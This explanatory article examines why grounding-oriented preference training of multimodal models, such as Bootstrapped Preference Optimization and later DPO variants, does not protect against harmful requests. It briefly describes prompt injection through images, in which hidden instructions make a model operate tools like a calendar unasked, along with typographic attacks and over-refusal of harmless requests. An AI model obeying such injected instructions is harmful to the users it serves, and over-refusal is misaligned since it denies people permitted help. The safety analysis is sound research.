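# Why training multimodal models to rely on images does not protect them from malicious prompts

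## Multimodal models, grounded answers and malicious inputs

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. The models discussed here answer in text. For example, someone might upload a photograph of a receipt and type a question about it. A good answer has to agree with the picture and, as a separate requirement, avoid helping anyone do harm.

Much of the work on the first requirement uses preference training, which raises the probability of the better of two candidate responses relative to the worse one. Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, used it to make models rely more on the image. The issues they left unresolved include malicious inputs that lead a model to produce harmful responses. The way a picture enters a language model helps explain why that omission matters.

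### From photograph to answer

A user might give a multimodal model a photograph of a bear and ask, "What animal is this?" The photograph is a grid of coloured pixels, but a language model works on vectors (lists of numbers) that represent tokens (words or pieces of words). The multimodal model therefore needs a component that converts the pixels into vectors.

The vision encoder, a neural network usually already trained on images, does the first half of that job. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures measuring 224 pixels on each side, which the encoder divides into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 16 rows of 16 patches, and the encoder outputs one vector for each patch, 256 in total.

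Those vectors are not yet in a form that the language model can use. A second component, the projector, maps them into the language model's input space. In LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, the projector is a single matrix:

H = W · Z

Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is the matrix that training adjusts, and H holds vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that this change improved results. Pi and colleagues started from LLaVA-1.5.

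The language model now receives one sequence containing the 256 image vectors and the vectors for the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing the Qwen 2.5 VL models, puts it plainly: the patch vectors go into the context like the embedding of any other token. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(tokenᵢ | image, question, earlier tokens)

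Every factor in the formula includes the image, but the formula does not specify how much the image must affect the answer. If the question and the earlier tokens already make one continuation very likely, the model can produce a fluent answer that the image barely influenced.

This three-part design is still the usual one. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder, a projector (there called a merger) and a language model, with extra connections that carry image information into the language model's first three layers. Some recent developers instead train the encoder from scratch together with the language model, and others drop the encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the language model. Brown and colleagues compared these options using the same total compute. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, but models without an encoder did worse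 on questions about images.

### What each stage of training teaches

Training a model like LLaVA starts with text pretraining, which is by far the largest stage. In this stage, the language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text and picks up most of its factual knowledge. Its developers often also train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before it processes any images.

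LLaVA's training on images had two stages. The first used 595,000 captioned images to train only the projector, leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged. The second, visual instruction tuning, trained both the projector and the language model on examples of requests about images paired with suitable answers. LLaVA's chatbot version used 158,000 of these examples. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote them from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 samples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second.

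Newer models get far more multimodal training. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the projector on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all the parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion, mixing in text-only material to preserve the model's language skills. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes growing interest in introducing images during the language model's pretraining. So not all models now have a gap in scale as wide as LLaVA's.

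Preference training, where developers use it, comes near the end of the training process. The model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same input, with one marked as better. What it learns depends on what "better" means in those pairs. For the bear photograph, a grounding pair might rank "a bear beside a river" above "a man beside a river" because the first is more faithful to the image. A safety pair ranks a less harmful response above a more harmful one. The training procedure can be identical for both kinds of pair.

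### Answers that come from habit

A multimodal model may mention a man when the picture shows a bear. Pi and colleagues argue that this happens because text pretraining is so much longer than training on images that the model sometimes answers from patterns it learned in text instead of from the image. This tendency is called pretraining bias, a term that has nothing to do with social prejudice.

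To illustrate this, they added more and more noise to the encoder's output for a picture of a bear. As the noise grew, the probability of "bear" fell and the probabilities of "Person", "Man", "People" and "Woman" rose until they overtook it. The example is suggestive, but falling back on common words is a reasonable way to predict when the evidence is poor. It shows what the model falls back on, but is weaker evidence of what happens when the picture is clear.

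A cleaner test uses a sharp image that contradicts common knowledge. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether models could count the legs in generated pictures of 91 familiar animals, each with one extra leg. A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog has probably relied on what dogs are usually like. *CounterCount* (2026) applies the same idea to features such as ears and wheels. *VTK-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models and found that misleading text supplied with the image had substantially less influence on larger models, but that the models' own language habits remained the main source of failure.

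A wrong leg count is a hallucination, meaning a statement about the image that the image does not support. Some papers, such as *HalluScope* (2026), also count conflicts with the accompanying text or established facts. Pretraining bias is only one cause of hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes cases where strong prior knowledge overrides the visual evidence from cases where the model misreads a complicated picture.

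The opposite quality is visual grounding, the degree to which a response depends on and agrees with what the image shows. Both conditions are needed because a model could correctly answer "four legs" for a picture of an ordinary dog without using the picture.

Refusal is a different kind of behaviour, in which a model declines to do what a request asks, whether or not it has understood the image. Refusals can be mistaken too. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to take "these items" across the border from Mexico to the United States. The model responded safely when the picture showed drugs, but it still treated the request as dangerous when the picture showed a suitcase. The researchers then took ten unsafe requests that the model had handled correctly and swapped in harmless pictures.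 The pass rate fell by 50%, though ten cases is a tiny sample. This failure is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and weak grounding seems to have caused it here.

### Grounded and harmful at once

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague's desk. The only thing on it is a laptop with a password on a yellow note stuck to the screen. The user asks, "How can I read her email while she's out?" The response can be right or wrong in two independent ways.

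| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Her password is on the yellow note. Log in while she's at lunch." | "There's a password on the yellow note, but I can't help you read her email." |
| **Ungrounded** | "Her password is on the whiteboard. Log in while she's at lunch." | "There's a telephone by the laptop. I can't help you read her email." |

The two answers in the bottom row describe things that are not in the photograph, and the two on the left help with the snooping. Correcting only the hallucination in the bottom-left answer produces the top-left answer, which is more accurate and more useful to the snoop. It would also score higher on a test that only compared each answer with the photograph.

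Security researchers make a similar distinction. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), separates attacks on a model's correctness, which might make it misdescribe a picture, from attacks on its harmlessness, which aim to make it produce content it should withhold. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes hallucinations from jailbreaks by their origin. Hallucinations arise spontaneously, typically when the context is incomplete or unfamiliar, while jailbreaks are deliberate.

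### Who attacks, and with what access

A malicious input is an image, text or both that someone uses to try to make a model produce a harmful response. It is a jailbreak if it succeeds against a model trained to refuse. The image may have subtly altered pixels, contain the request as written words, or be an ordinary photograph that makes a vague question dangerous.

In the desk example, the user wants the harmful answer, and a refusal stops them from getting it. But the attacker can also be someone else, who plants an image where other people will come across it, such as on a web page. Jain and colleagues describe attacks in which hidden instructions in an image take effect when an innocent user asks a model about the image. In one case, the altered image caused a model connected to other software to operate tools such as a calendar, although the user had not asked it to. Because the user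 is the victim in these attacks, checking their words for bad intent will find nothing.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen response and adjust the image accordingly. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read the replies, so they must use trial and error or build the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Access between these two levels is fairly common with multimodal models because developers often reuse public parts. LLaVA, for instance, uses the vision encoder of CLIP, an openly available model, without changing it. If a company combined an unmodified public encoder with a secret language model, an attacker could still study the exact encoder used in the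 product.

Of the 65 studies Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box access and 4 partial access, while 9 mixed several assumptions. Keeping the weights private therefore rules out some methods, but not those in the 36 black-box studies, which don't need the weights.

### Counting harmful responses

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of malicious inputs that get a harmful response:

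attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks

If a tester tries 200 malicious inputs and gets 50 harmful responses, the rate is 50/200, or 25%. A lower rate is safer. Other researchers report a safety rate, the share of responses that a judge considers safe. If each input gets one response and the judge marks every response either safe or harmful, the same test gives a safety rate of 150/200, or 75%. Li and colleagues report a safety rate of 0.61 for LLaVA before their own safety training, so about four in ten responses on their test set were unsafe.

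Both figures depend on the judge. Chen and colleagues warn that evaluators often count hallucinated output as a successful attack, even when the supposedly dangerous instructions are nonsense. If 10 of the 50 harmful responses above turned out to be nonsense, the attack success rate would drop to 20% with no change in the model. Both figures also leave out over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% and 100% but be useless. A fair test therefore also needs harmless requests and a separate count of how many the model refuses.

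Grounding and safety may improve together. Li and colleagues trace the safety problems they observed, including over-refusal, to a weak connection between the vision encoder and the language model, which suggests that strengthening this connection could help with both. Chen and colleagues argue that reducing hallucinations can indirectly protect against jailbreaks, but their example concerns models that play fictional characters, not models that describe pictures. The desk photograph is a counterexample, since a model that identifies the note correctly still needs a reason to withhold the password. It is therefore unclear whether better grounding also makes a model refuse more reliably.

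## Preference training that makes models rely on the image

Bootstrapped Preference Optimization trains an existing multimodal model to rank accurate answers about an image above plausible but wrong ones. Pi and colleagues wanted to avoid paying people to compare answers, so much of their method is about producing the wrong answers automatically. The training step is a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which other researchers developed for text-only language models.

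### An old preference and a new one

Pi and colleagues describe a multimodal model as a mixture of two distributions over answers, one learned from text and the other from images. They expect the text distribution to dominate when the image is poor or when the image training did not cover its contents well. They compare the model to a blind person who regains their sight after a cornea transplant but still prefers to walk on tactile paving. Because they treat answering from word patterns as an old preference and answering from the image as a new one the model has yet to acquire, preference training is a natural remedy.

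### Building 168,000 pairs

The better responses in the pairs came from three existing datasets:

- 57,906 from ShareGPT-V, a set of detailed captions by GPT-4V
- 55,445 from LLaVAR, which has questions and answers about images containing a lot of writing
- 54,359 from LLaVA-Instruct, the conversations that LLaVA's developers used for visual instruction tuning

That makes 167,710 in total. Pi and colleagues treated all of these responses as correct, although language models wrote many of them, and the model behind LLaVA-Instruct was not given the images. Some of the "better" responses therefore probably contain mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they did not filter out low-quality data.

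The worse responses came from two methods. The first, image-weakened prompting, added noise to the image vectors, as in the bear example, and had the model answer the question from this degraded input. The response usually still relates to the picture, because part of the signal survives, but it contains more of the errors this particular model tends to make.

Error injection does not use the image. The researchers gave a question and its correct response to Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, and told it to pretend that it could see the picture. It had to change details such as the objects present, their attributes or their number, while keeping the result common in reality. In one of the examples the prompt gave it to imitate, the correct response is that an apple is black and the altered response is that it is yellow. A model relying on what apples are usually like would be more likely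 to answer yellow, so such a pair directly penalises pretraining bias.

Pi and colleagues deliberately made both techniques produce responses that are clearly worse than the originals, because when two responses are about equally good, even a human's choice between them is unreliable and can harm the training.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

The mathematics starts from a simple model of how often one response beats another, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

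P(r₁ ≻ r₂ | I, q) = exp(φ(I, q, r₁)) / [exp(φ(I, q, r₁)) + exp(φ(I, q, r₂))] = σ(φ(I, q, r₁) − φ(I, q, r₂))

Here I is the image, q is the question, r₁ and r₂ are the two responses, and ≻ means "beats". The reward φ measures how good a response is. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. If r₁'s reward is higher by 1, r₁ wins about 73% of the time.

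Training should then raise the expected reward without moving the model too far from where it started:

J(π_θ) = E[φ(I, q, r)] − η · KL(π_θ ‖ π₀)

In this formula, π_θ is the model being trained and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. E is the average over images, questions and the model's own responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and η sets the weight of the penalty on that difference.

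The older way to pursue this goal was to train a separate reward model and then use reinforcement learning to raise its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut. The best possible model for the objective above has a known form:

π*(r | I, q) = π₀(r | I, q) · exp(φ(I, q, r) / η) / Z(I, q)

Z(I, q) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to 1 but is impossible to compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives:

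φ(I, q, r) = η log [π*(r | I, q) / π₀(r | I, q)] + η log Z(I, q)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same question about the same image, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on probabilities the two models can supply:

L = − Σ log σ( η log [π_θ(r_w | I, q) / π₀(r_w | I, q)] − η log [π_θ(r_l | I, q) / π₀(r_l | I, q)] )

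The sum runs over all the pairs. In each pair, r_w is the better (winning) response and r_l is the worse (losing) one. Each fraction compares how likely a response is now with how likely it was at the start of training. Training lowers L by raising the first fraction relative to the second.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss for each pair is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If η is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better response and cuts that of the worse one to a tenth, the value inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.1), or about 0.30, and the loss falls to about 0.55. The loss would fall by the same amount if the probability of the better response stayed the same and that of the worse one dropped to a twentieth of its original value.

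Pi and colleagues observed something close to that last case. During training, the probability of the worse responses fell steadily while that of the better ones stayed roughly level, so the method worked mostly by making the worse ones less likely. It is uncertain how far such a change carries over to other kinds of input, and *Direct Preference Optimization* lists behaviour on inputs unlike the training data as an open question.

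### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Pi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Two passes over the data on eight GPUs took about 17 hours for the smaller model and 28 for the larger.

They evaluated the models on three benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge. MM-Vet tests six abilities, including recognising objects, reading text and spatial reasoning. LLaVA-Bench has 60 open-ended tasks. Object HalBench has models describe pictures in detail and counts the objects in their descriptions that are not in the picture.

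| | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet, total | 31.7 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 41.4 |
| MM-Vet, reading text | 22.9 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 31.6 |
| MM-Vet, knowledge | 16.8 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.8 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 74.4 |
| Responses with a hallucination | 45.9% | 31.9% | 45.2% | 27.3% |
| Object mentions that were hallucinations | 23.7% | 15.1% | 21.8% | 12.9% |

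After training, the 7B model matched the untrained 13B model's total score on MM-Vet, but almost a third of its descriptions still contained a hallucination.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) reports MM-Vet scores, graded by a newer judge, of 38.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B without preference training and 72.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later model of similar size.

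To test whether the worse responses mattered, Pi and colleagues also trained the models on the better responses alone, using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers. This raised the MM-Vet total by about 1.5 points for each model, to 33.3 for the 7B model and 38.3 for the 13B model, compared with about 5 points for the full method. Most of the improvement therefore depended on having worse responses to compare with the better ones.

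Another experiment tested the effect of the image noise. When the 7B model generated its worse responses from clean images, its MM-Vet total rose only from 31.7 to 32.4, compared with 34.3 when the images were noisy. This supports the idea that deliberately exposing pretraining bias helps, though 1.9 points on one benchmark is modest evidence. The full method scored 36.8, which suggests that injecting errors also helped, but the researchers did not report a run with injected errors alone.

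The gain in reading text could make a model easier to attack with typographic images, which carry the request as written words and work only if the model can read them. Most of the 7B model's gain seems to have come from the data, a third of which concerned images full of writing. Supervised fine-tuning on the better responses had already raised its reading score from 22.9 to 28.4. This pattern did not hold for the 13B model, whose score fell from 29.1 to 27.0 after the same fine-tuning.

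### The stated limitation

None of the three benchmarks tests how a model responds to harmful requests. Pi and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they did not consider "the malicious inputs that may cause [the] model to produce harmful responses". They write that this "may lead to undesired consequences" and leave the issue to future research.

The ten works they cite at that point all have titles about text-only language models. Some are about training assistants to be harmless or to follow human values. Others cover jailbreak prompts for chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructions hidden in material a model processes, or ways to detect and resist such attacks. The researchers knew about attacks through images, since they cite two works on them elsewhere in the paper. One of these is MLLM-Protector, a separate safety method that Pi and several of the same co-authors developed.

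According to the title of another of the ten works, fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when nobody intends it to. Bootstrapped Preference Optimization is a form of fine-tuning, but its paper does not include a count of harmful responses before and after training, which would have shown whether the method had this effect.

### Making the image count in the loss

Later researchers questioned whether this kind of training makes a model look at the image. The DPO loss compares two responses to the same image, so a model can lower the loss by learning which wording tends to belong to correct answers, without checking that wording against the image. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) makes this criticism, describing the image in standard DPO as merely a static condition.

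Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, found evidence that a model can rely little on images after preference training on text responses. They gave 100 images, both intact and badly degraded by noise, to a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained this way. Its performance differed by only 9% between the two. If the model had been relying on the images, it should have performed much worse when most of their content was destroyed.

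One remedy is to keep the response the same and change the image. *mDPO* (2024) adds a loss term of this kind:

L_image = − log σ( η log [π_θ(r_w | I, q) / π₀(r_w | I, q)] − η log [π_θ(r_w | I′, q) / π₀(r_w | I′, q)] )

I′ is an image that fits the question and the response less well than I does. The wording is identical on both sides, so the model can only use the image to determine which side should score higher. The ordinary DPO loss allows the better response to become less likely during training, and an added anchor term prevents this.

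The image-side term has a weaker mathematical basis than the original loss. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* describes such objectives as resting on a loose approximation. The derivation above suggests one reason, which is that Z depends on the image and so no longer cancels when the two sides have different images.

How much the image changes also matters. If I′ is pure noise, the model may learn only to recognise noise. Jiang and colleagues' method, MFPO, therefore adds noise only to the parts of the picture that the better response is about. It picks out key words in the response and finds the matching regions with an image segmentation model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucination from 53.6% to 13.4%, compared with 21.7% when noise was added to the whole picture. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model with the method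 from *mDPO* on the same source data, the figure was 29.3%.

The starting figure of 53.6% differs from the 45.9% that Pi and colleagues reported for the same model on the same benchmark. Researchers run Object HalBench in different ways, sometimes with a different number of images, so comparisons are most reliable within a single paper.

*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) extends the idea by ordering preferences according to how strongly the visual evidence supports the answer. It reports gains on both hallucination and general benchmarks.

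### Worse responses that are sometimes right

Another difficulty is that some of the automatically generated worse responses are correct. A model that cannot see a picture of a brown bear may still guess that the bear is brown, and training would then penalise a true statement.

In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this damage. They generated one set of worse responses by masking the whole image, which forced the model to answer from the question and its general knowledge. They generated another set by masking the text, which produced descriptions full of unrequested visual detail. The safety method Blind Preference Optimization also uses responses made without the image as rejected examples.

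They then replaced the DPO loss for these pairs with a more tolerant one. If s is the value of σ(...) in the DPO loss, the original loss for a pair is −log s, and the new one is:

L = (1 − sᵏ) / k

When k is close to 0, this is almost identical to the DPO loss. When k is 1, it becomes 1 − s, which gives a much smaller gradient for pairs that the model ranks opposite to their label. For a pair with s = 0.1, the gradient is a tenth as large as with ordinary DPO. The method sets k during training and makes it larger when the model barely distinguishes the two responses, since those pairs are more likely to be mislabeled.

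The new method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench responses that contained a hallucination from 53.6% to 25.7%, while ordinary DPO on the original data cut it to 32.0%. Zhang and colleagues also used VLind-Bench, which tests for reliance on language habits. On its language-prior measure, where higher is better, the model scored 0.0 before preference training, 25.4 after ordinary DPO, and 44.0 after the new method.

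In the same experiment, training with *mDPO*, an image-side method, lowered the hallucination rate to 35.3% but raised the language-prior score only to 0.4. A model can evidently hallucinate less in its descriptions and still rely on language habits when a test targets them, so hallucination rates alone are an incomplete measure of visual grounding.

### Better responses that the model would never give

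The better responses can also weaken training. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO barely learns from a response that the reference model would almost never produce. The loss depends on ratios, so raising a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion lowers the loss as much as raising it from 0.01% to 10%, even though the model will still almost never give the one-in-a-billion response.

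They checked this on 200 responses that GPT-4V had heavily corrected. Ordinary DPO left the probabilities of these responses almost unchanged. Their solution, OPA-DPO, adds a step before the preference training:

1. The model answers questions about a set of images.
2. GPT-4V corrects the hallucinations in those answers, changing as little as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers, together with the dataset's own answers, makes both more likely.
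4. Preference training starts from this new model, which also becomes the reference model.

Training on only 4,800 samples cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench responses with a hallucination from 55.7% to 13.0%, or to 23.0% without the extra fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues object that injected errors are not the model's own, so training against them does little to suppress the mistakes it actually makes. By this reasoning, Bootstrapped Preference Optimization has a related weakness in its rejected responses, some of which contain injected errors, although the responses to noisy images do come from the model itself.

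OPA-DPO also made the model more cautious. On AMBER, an image-description benchmark, the model mentioned 47.9% of the objects in the picture, down from 51.6%. Yang and colleagues describe this as a slightly conservative strategy that avoids uncertain statements. This caution concerns what the picture contains and is not directly related to harmful requests.

### False premises and errors that people miss

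The 2026 methods target narrower failures on newer models. Khayatan and colleagues studied questions that assume something is in the picture when it isn't, such as what logo appears on the batter's cap in a baseball scene with no cap. On their HalluScope benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected only about 6% of these false premises and Qwen2-VL-7B about 58%, although both usually answered correctly when asked directly whether an object was present.

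The HalluVL-DPO method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight of 1, 2 or 3, before adjusting for the type of question. A pair gets the highest weight if one response mentions an object that the other does not, and the lowest if the two mean nearly the same thing. After training on 20,000 samples, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 85% of the false premises and Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 83%. But LLaVA's recognition of objects that were present fell from 95% to 84%, while Qwen2-VL's fell by only about one point. A newer Qwen3-VL model rejected 82% of the false premises without this training, so more extensive general training may already deal with much of the problem.

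Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, dropped preference pairs altogether. In their method, DAPO-V, the model answers each question eight times and another model judges whether each answer is correct. Correct answers earn a reward of 1. Wrong answers incur a penalty that depends on how hard the error is for people to notice:

reward for a wrong answer = −c · (1 − a)

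Here a is the share of people who judged the item correctly in an earlier study, and c is a multiplier that the procedure adjusts during training. People easily notice when a caption describes a cloudy sky as clear, but only 20% spotted the error in a claim that a boat was made of wood. The penalty for a mistake on the boat item is therefore 0.8 × c.

On these hard-to-spot items, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 38% to 59% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 65% with DAPO-V. Pang and colleagues also showed ten people hallucinations from three versions of another model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. The participants caught 70% of the untrained model's errors, 60% of the errors after ordinary reinforcement learning and 77% of those after DAPO-V. The study was small, and the researchers prompted the models to make bold guesses, but it suggests that training for accuracy alone can leave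 errors that are harder to catch.

Two details of DAPO-V could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, though Pang and colleagues did not test whether either does. The judge marks unnecessary refusals as wrong, which pushes the model toward answering. The objective also has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so no term in it preserves the model's other behaviour.

### What the evaluations covered

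The same gap runs through the later work on grounding.

| Method | Evaluated on |
|---|---|
| Noise-aware optimisation (Zhang and colleagues) | VLind-Bench, Object HalBench, AMBER, MMHalBench |
| MFPO (Jiang and colleagues) | Object HalBench, AMBER, MMHalBench, LLaVA-Bench |
| OPA-DPO (Yang and colleagues) | Object HalBench, AMBER, MMHalBench, POPE |
| HalluVL-DPO (Khayatan and colleagues) | HalluScope, CP-Bench, POPE, HallusionBench, CHAIR, MME, ScienceQA, MM-Vet |
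| DAPO-V (Pang and colleagues) | Its own test set, HallusionBench, CHAIR, MMMU, OCRBench v2, a human study |

All of these benchmarks, and the *mDPO* scores in these comparisons, measure hallucination, reliance on language habits or general ability. None of them measures how often a model complies with harmful requests.

Some terms in this research can be mistaken for claims about resisting attacks. Jiang and colleagues put "trustworthy" in their title, but their trustworthiness benchmarks all measure hallucination. They also report that MFPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on "adversarial" questions from 1.08 to 3.67 out of 6. Those questions are a category in MMHalBench and involve no attacker. In POPE and HalluScope, an "adversarial" object is one that would fit the scene but is not there.

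Refusals affect some of the scores, but inconsistently. For CP-Bench, which tests false premises, Khayatan and colleagues told the judge to treat a refusal as a sign that the model had not accepted the premise, so a model that declined to answer would do well on the questions with false premises. The judge in DAPO-V would mark the same response wrong if it considered the refusal unnecessary.

Khayatan and colleagues write that grounding outputs more in the image should make models safer and more trusted. They offer this as a hope about the wider impact of their work and did not test it with harmful requests. The only misuse they describe in detail is that someone could swap the better and worse responses to train a model to hallucinate more.

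## What the grounding objective leaves unchanged about harmful requests

The evaluations of grounding methods did not count harmful responses, so they do not show whether the training changes how often a model refuses. The loss has no term for refusals, and its penalty favours the starting model's existing behaviour, so its design gives no reason to expect grounding training to produce refusals. The effect in practice is harder to predict, because training on one kind of input can alter a model's behaviour on another.

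### Both responses answer the question

The DPO loss is a sum over preference pairs, so it directly trains the model only on the distinctions in those pairs. None of the three datasets used in Bootstrapped Preference Optimization is a collection of harmful requests, and a refusal would rarely be the right response to their prompts.

The pairs teach a model to prefer accurate descriptions of an image. In one example from the prompt that Pi and colleagues used to inject errors, the question is what is to the left of a boy, and the correct answer, a dog, is changed to a cat. In another, a wristwatch with a circular face and a black strap becomes one with a rectangular face and a brown strap. Both responses in each pair do what the user asked, and neither is more harmful.

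The loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of two responses, each of which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the responses start with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. When one response says that the colour of the apple is black and the other that it is yellow, only the last word affects the loss. Refusals, however, usually differ from answers in their opening words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on earlier evidence that the first token largely determines whether a model refuses. A pair of responses with a shared opening does not directly train the model's choice of that token.

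Some pairs of responses have different openings, because the model writes its responses to noisy images from scratch. If it sometimes replies that it can't make out the picture, that reply becomes the worse response in a pair, and training makes the model less likely to give it. This would slightly discourage the model from declining to answer, for reasons unrelated to harm.

Adding harmful requests to the data would not help if the preferred answer were still the more accurate one. In the desk example, a grounding pair could rank a harmful answer that locates the password correctly above one that doesn't.

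### What the penalty preserves

The objective also penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. Pi and colleagues consider this penalty critical for preventing overfitting and keeping the model's output from collapsing into a narrow range of responses. But the penalty discourages changes to both good and bad behaviour, so it favours refusing the types of request that the reference model reliably refuses and complying with those it usually fulfils.

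This pull persists even when the reward favours a different response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses a choice between two responses with a penalty weight of 1. The trained model matches the reward model's preferences only if the reference model gives both responses the same probability. For example, if the reward model prefers a refusal by 60 to 40 but the reference model refuses only 30% of the time, the trained model would refuse about 39% of the time.

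Pi and colleagues' objective averages both the reward and the penalty over the training distribution of images and questions. If that distribution contains no harmful requests, the objective does not directly penalize changes in how the model handles them. Developers therefore can't rely on the penalty to preserve good refusals either.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a reference model complies with a particular harmful request 70% of the time and refuses 30% of the time. At the optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/η). The odds of complying therefore change as follows:

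new odds = old odds × exp((φ_comply − φ_refuse) / η)

The old odds are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. Here η is 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Pi and colleagues define the reward as a number between 0 and 1, so the differences below are modest.

| Difference in reward | Odds multiplied by | Compliance after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 70% |
| 0.1 for an accurate, compliant answer | 2.72 | 86% |
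| 0.3 for refusing | 0.05 | 10% |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 24% |

If a grounding reward scores the refusal and the compliant answer equally, it does not change how often the model complies. A model that complied 70% of the time before training will still do so afterward. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves more generally that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the best possible model unchanged.

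The 86% compliance rate could arise if the grounding reward gives credit for correct visual details, since a short refusal contains few of them. A safety reward for refusing, used alone, lowers compliance to 10%. Adding the grounding reward cancels part of that effect and raises compliance to 24%.

Compliant answers can also differ in accuracy. Suppose the 70% compliance rate consists of 35% accurate answers and 35% inaccurate ones, all refusals are accurate, and every accurate response earns an extra reward of 0.1. Compliance then falls from 70% to about 61%, but accurate compliance rises from 35% to about 45%. The attack success rate would fall even though the attacker received usable help more often.

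The grounding data cannot determine which of these cases applies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons identify a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and that many reward functions can explain the same preferences. When a harmful request appears in no pair, no comparison constrains the reward. Equal rewards are therefore an assumption about how the training carries over to such requests.

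### Average inputs and chosen inputs

Grounding training minimises an average loss:

minimise over θ: E₍I,q₎~D [ loss(θ; I, q) ]

An attacker has a different problem:

maximise over (I, q) in A: p_θ(harmful response | I, q)

D is the distribution of training inputs, and A is the set of inputs the attacker can construct. Suppose a model refuses all harmful requests except those with one odd phrasing, which turns up once in 100,000 requests. Its average compliance is almost zero, but anyone who discovers the phrasing can get a harmful response every time. A low average loss is therefore little evidence of how a model handles such rare inputs, even when the loss measures harm. The grounding loss is also an average over D, whereas the attacker can choose any input in A, and it measures accuracy rather than harm.

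Changing only the inputs would leave the other difference in place. Jian and Yang (2026) point out in *TPO* that DPO implicitly assumes that preferences in use will follow the same distribution as its training data. Their method trains against the worst case within a set distance of that data, including small adversarial changes to the vectors that represent a prompt. With grounding pairs, it would concentrate on nearby inputs for which the model ranks descriptions badly, but it would not search for inputs that produce harmful responses.

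A reward for refusing addresses harm directly, but the formula for the optimum shows that it can only make compliance rare, not eliminate it. In the example above, the largest possible reward difference, 1, would still leave compliance at about 0.01%. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves, under its assumptions about text models, that if a behaviour has a probability above zero, however small, some prompt can trigger it.

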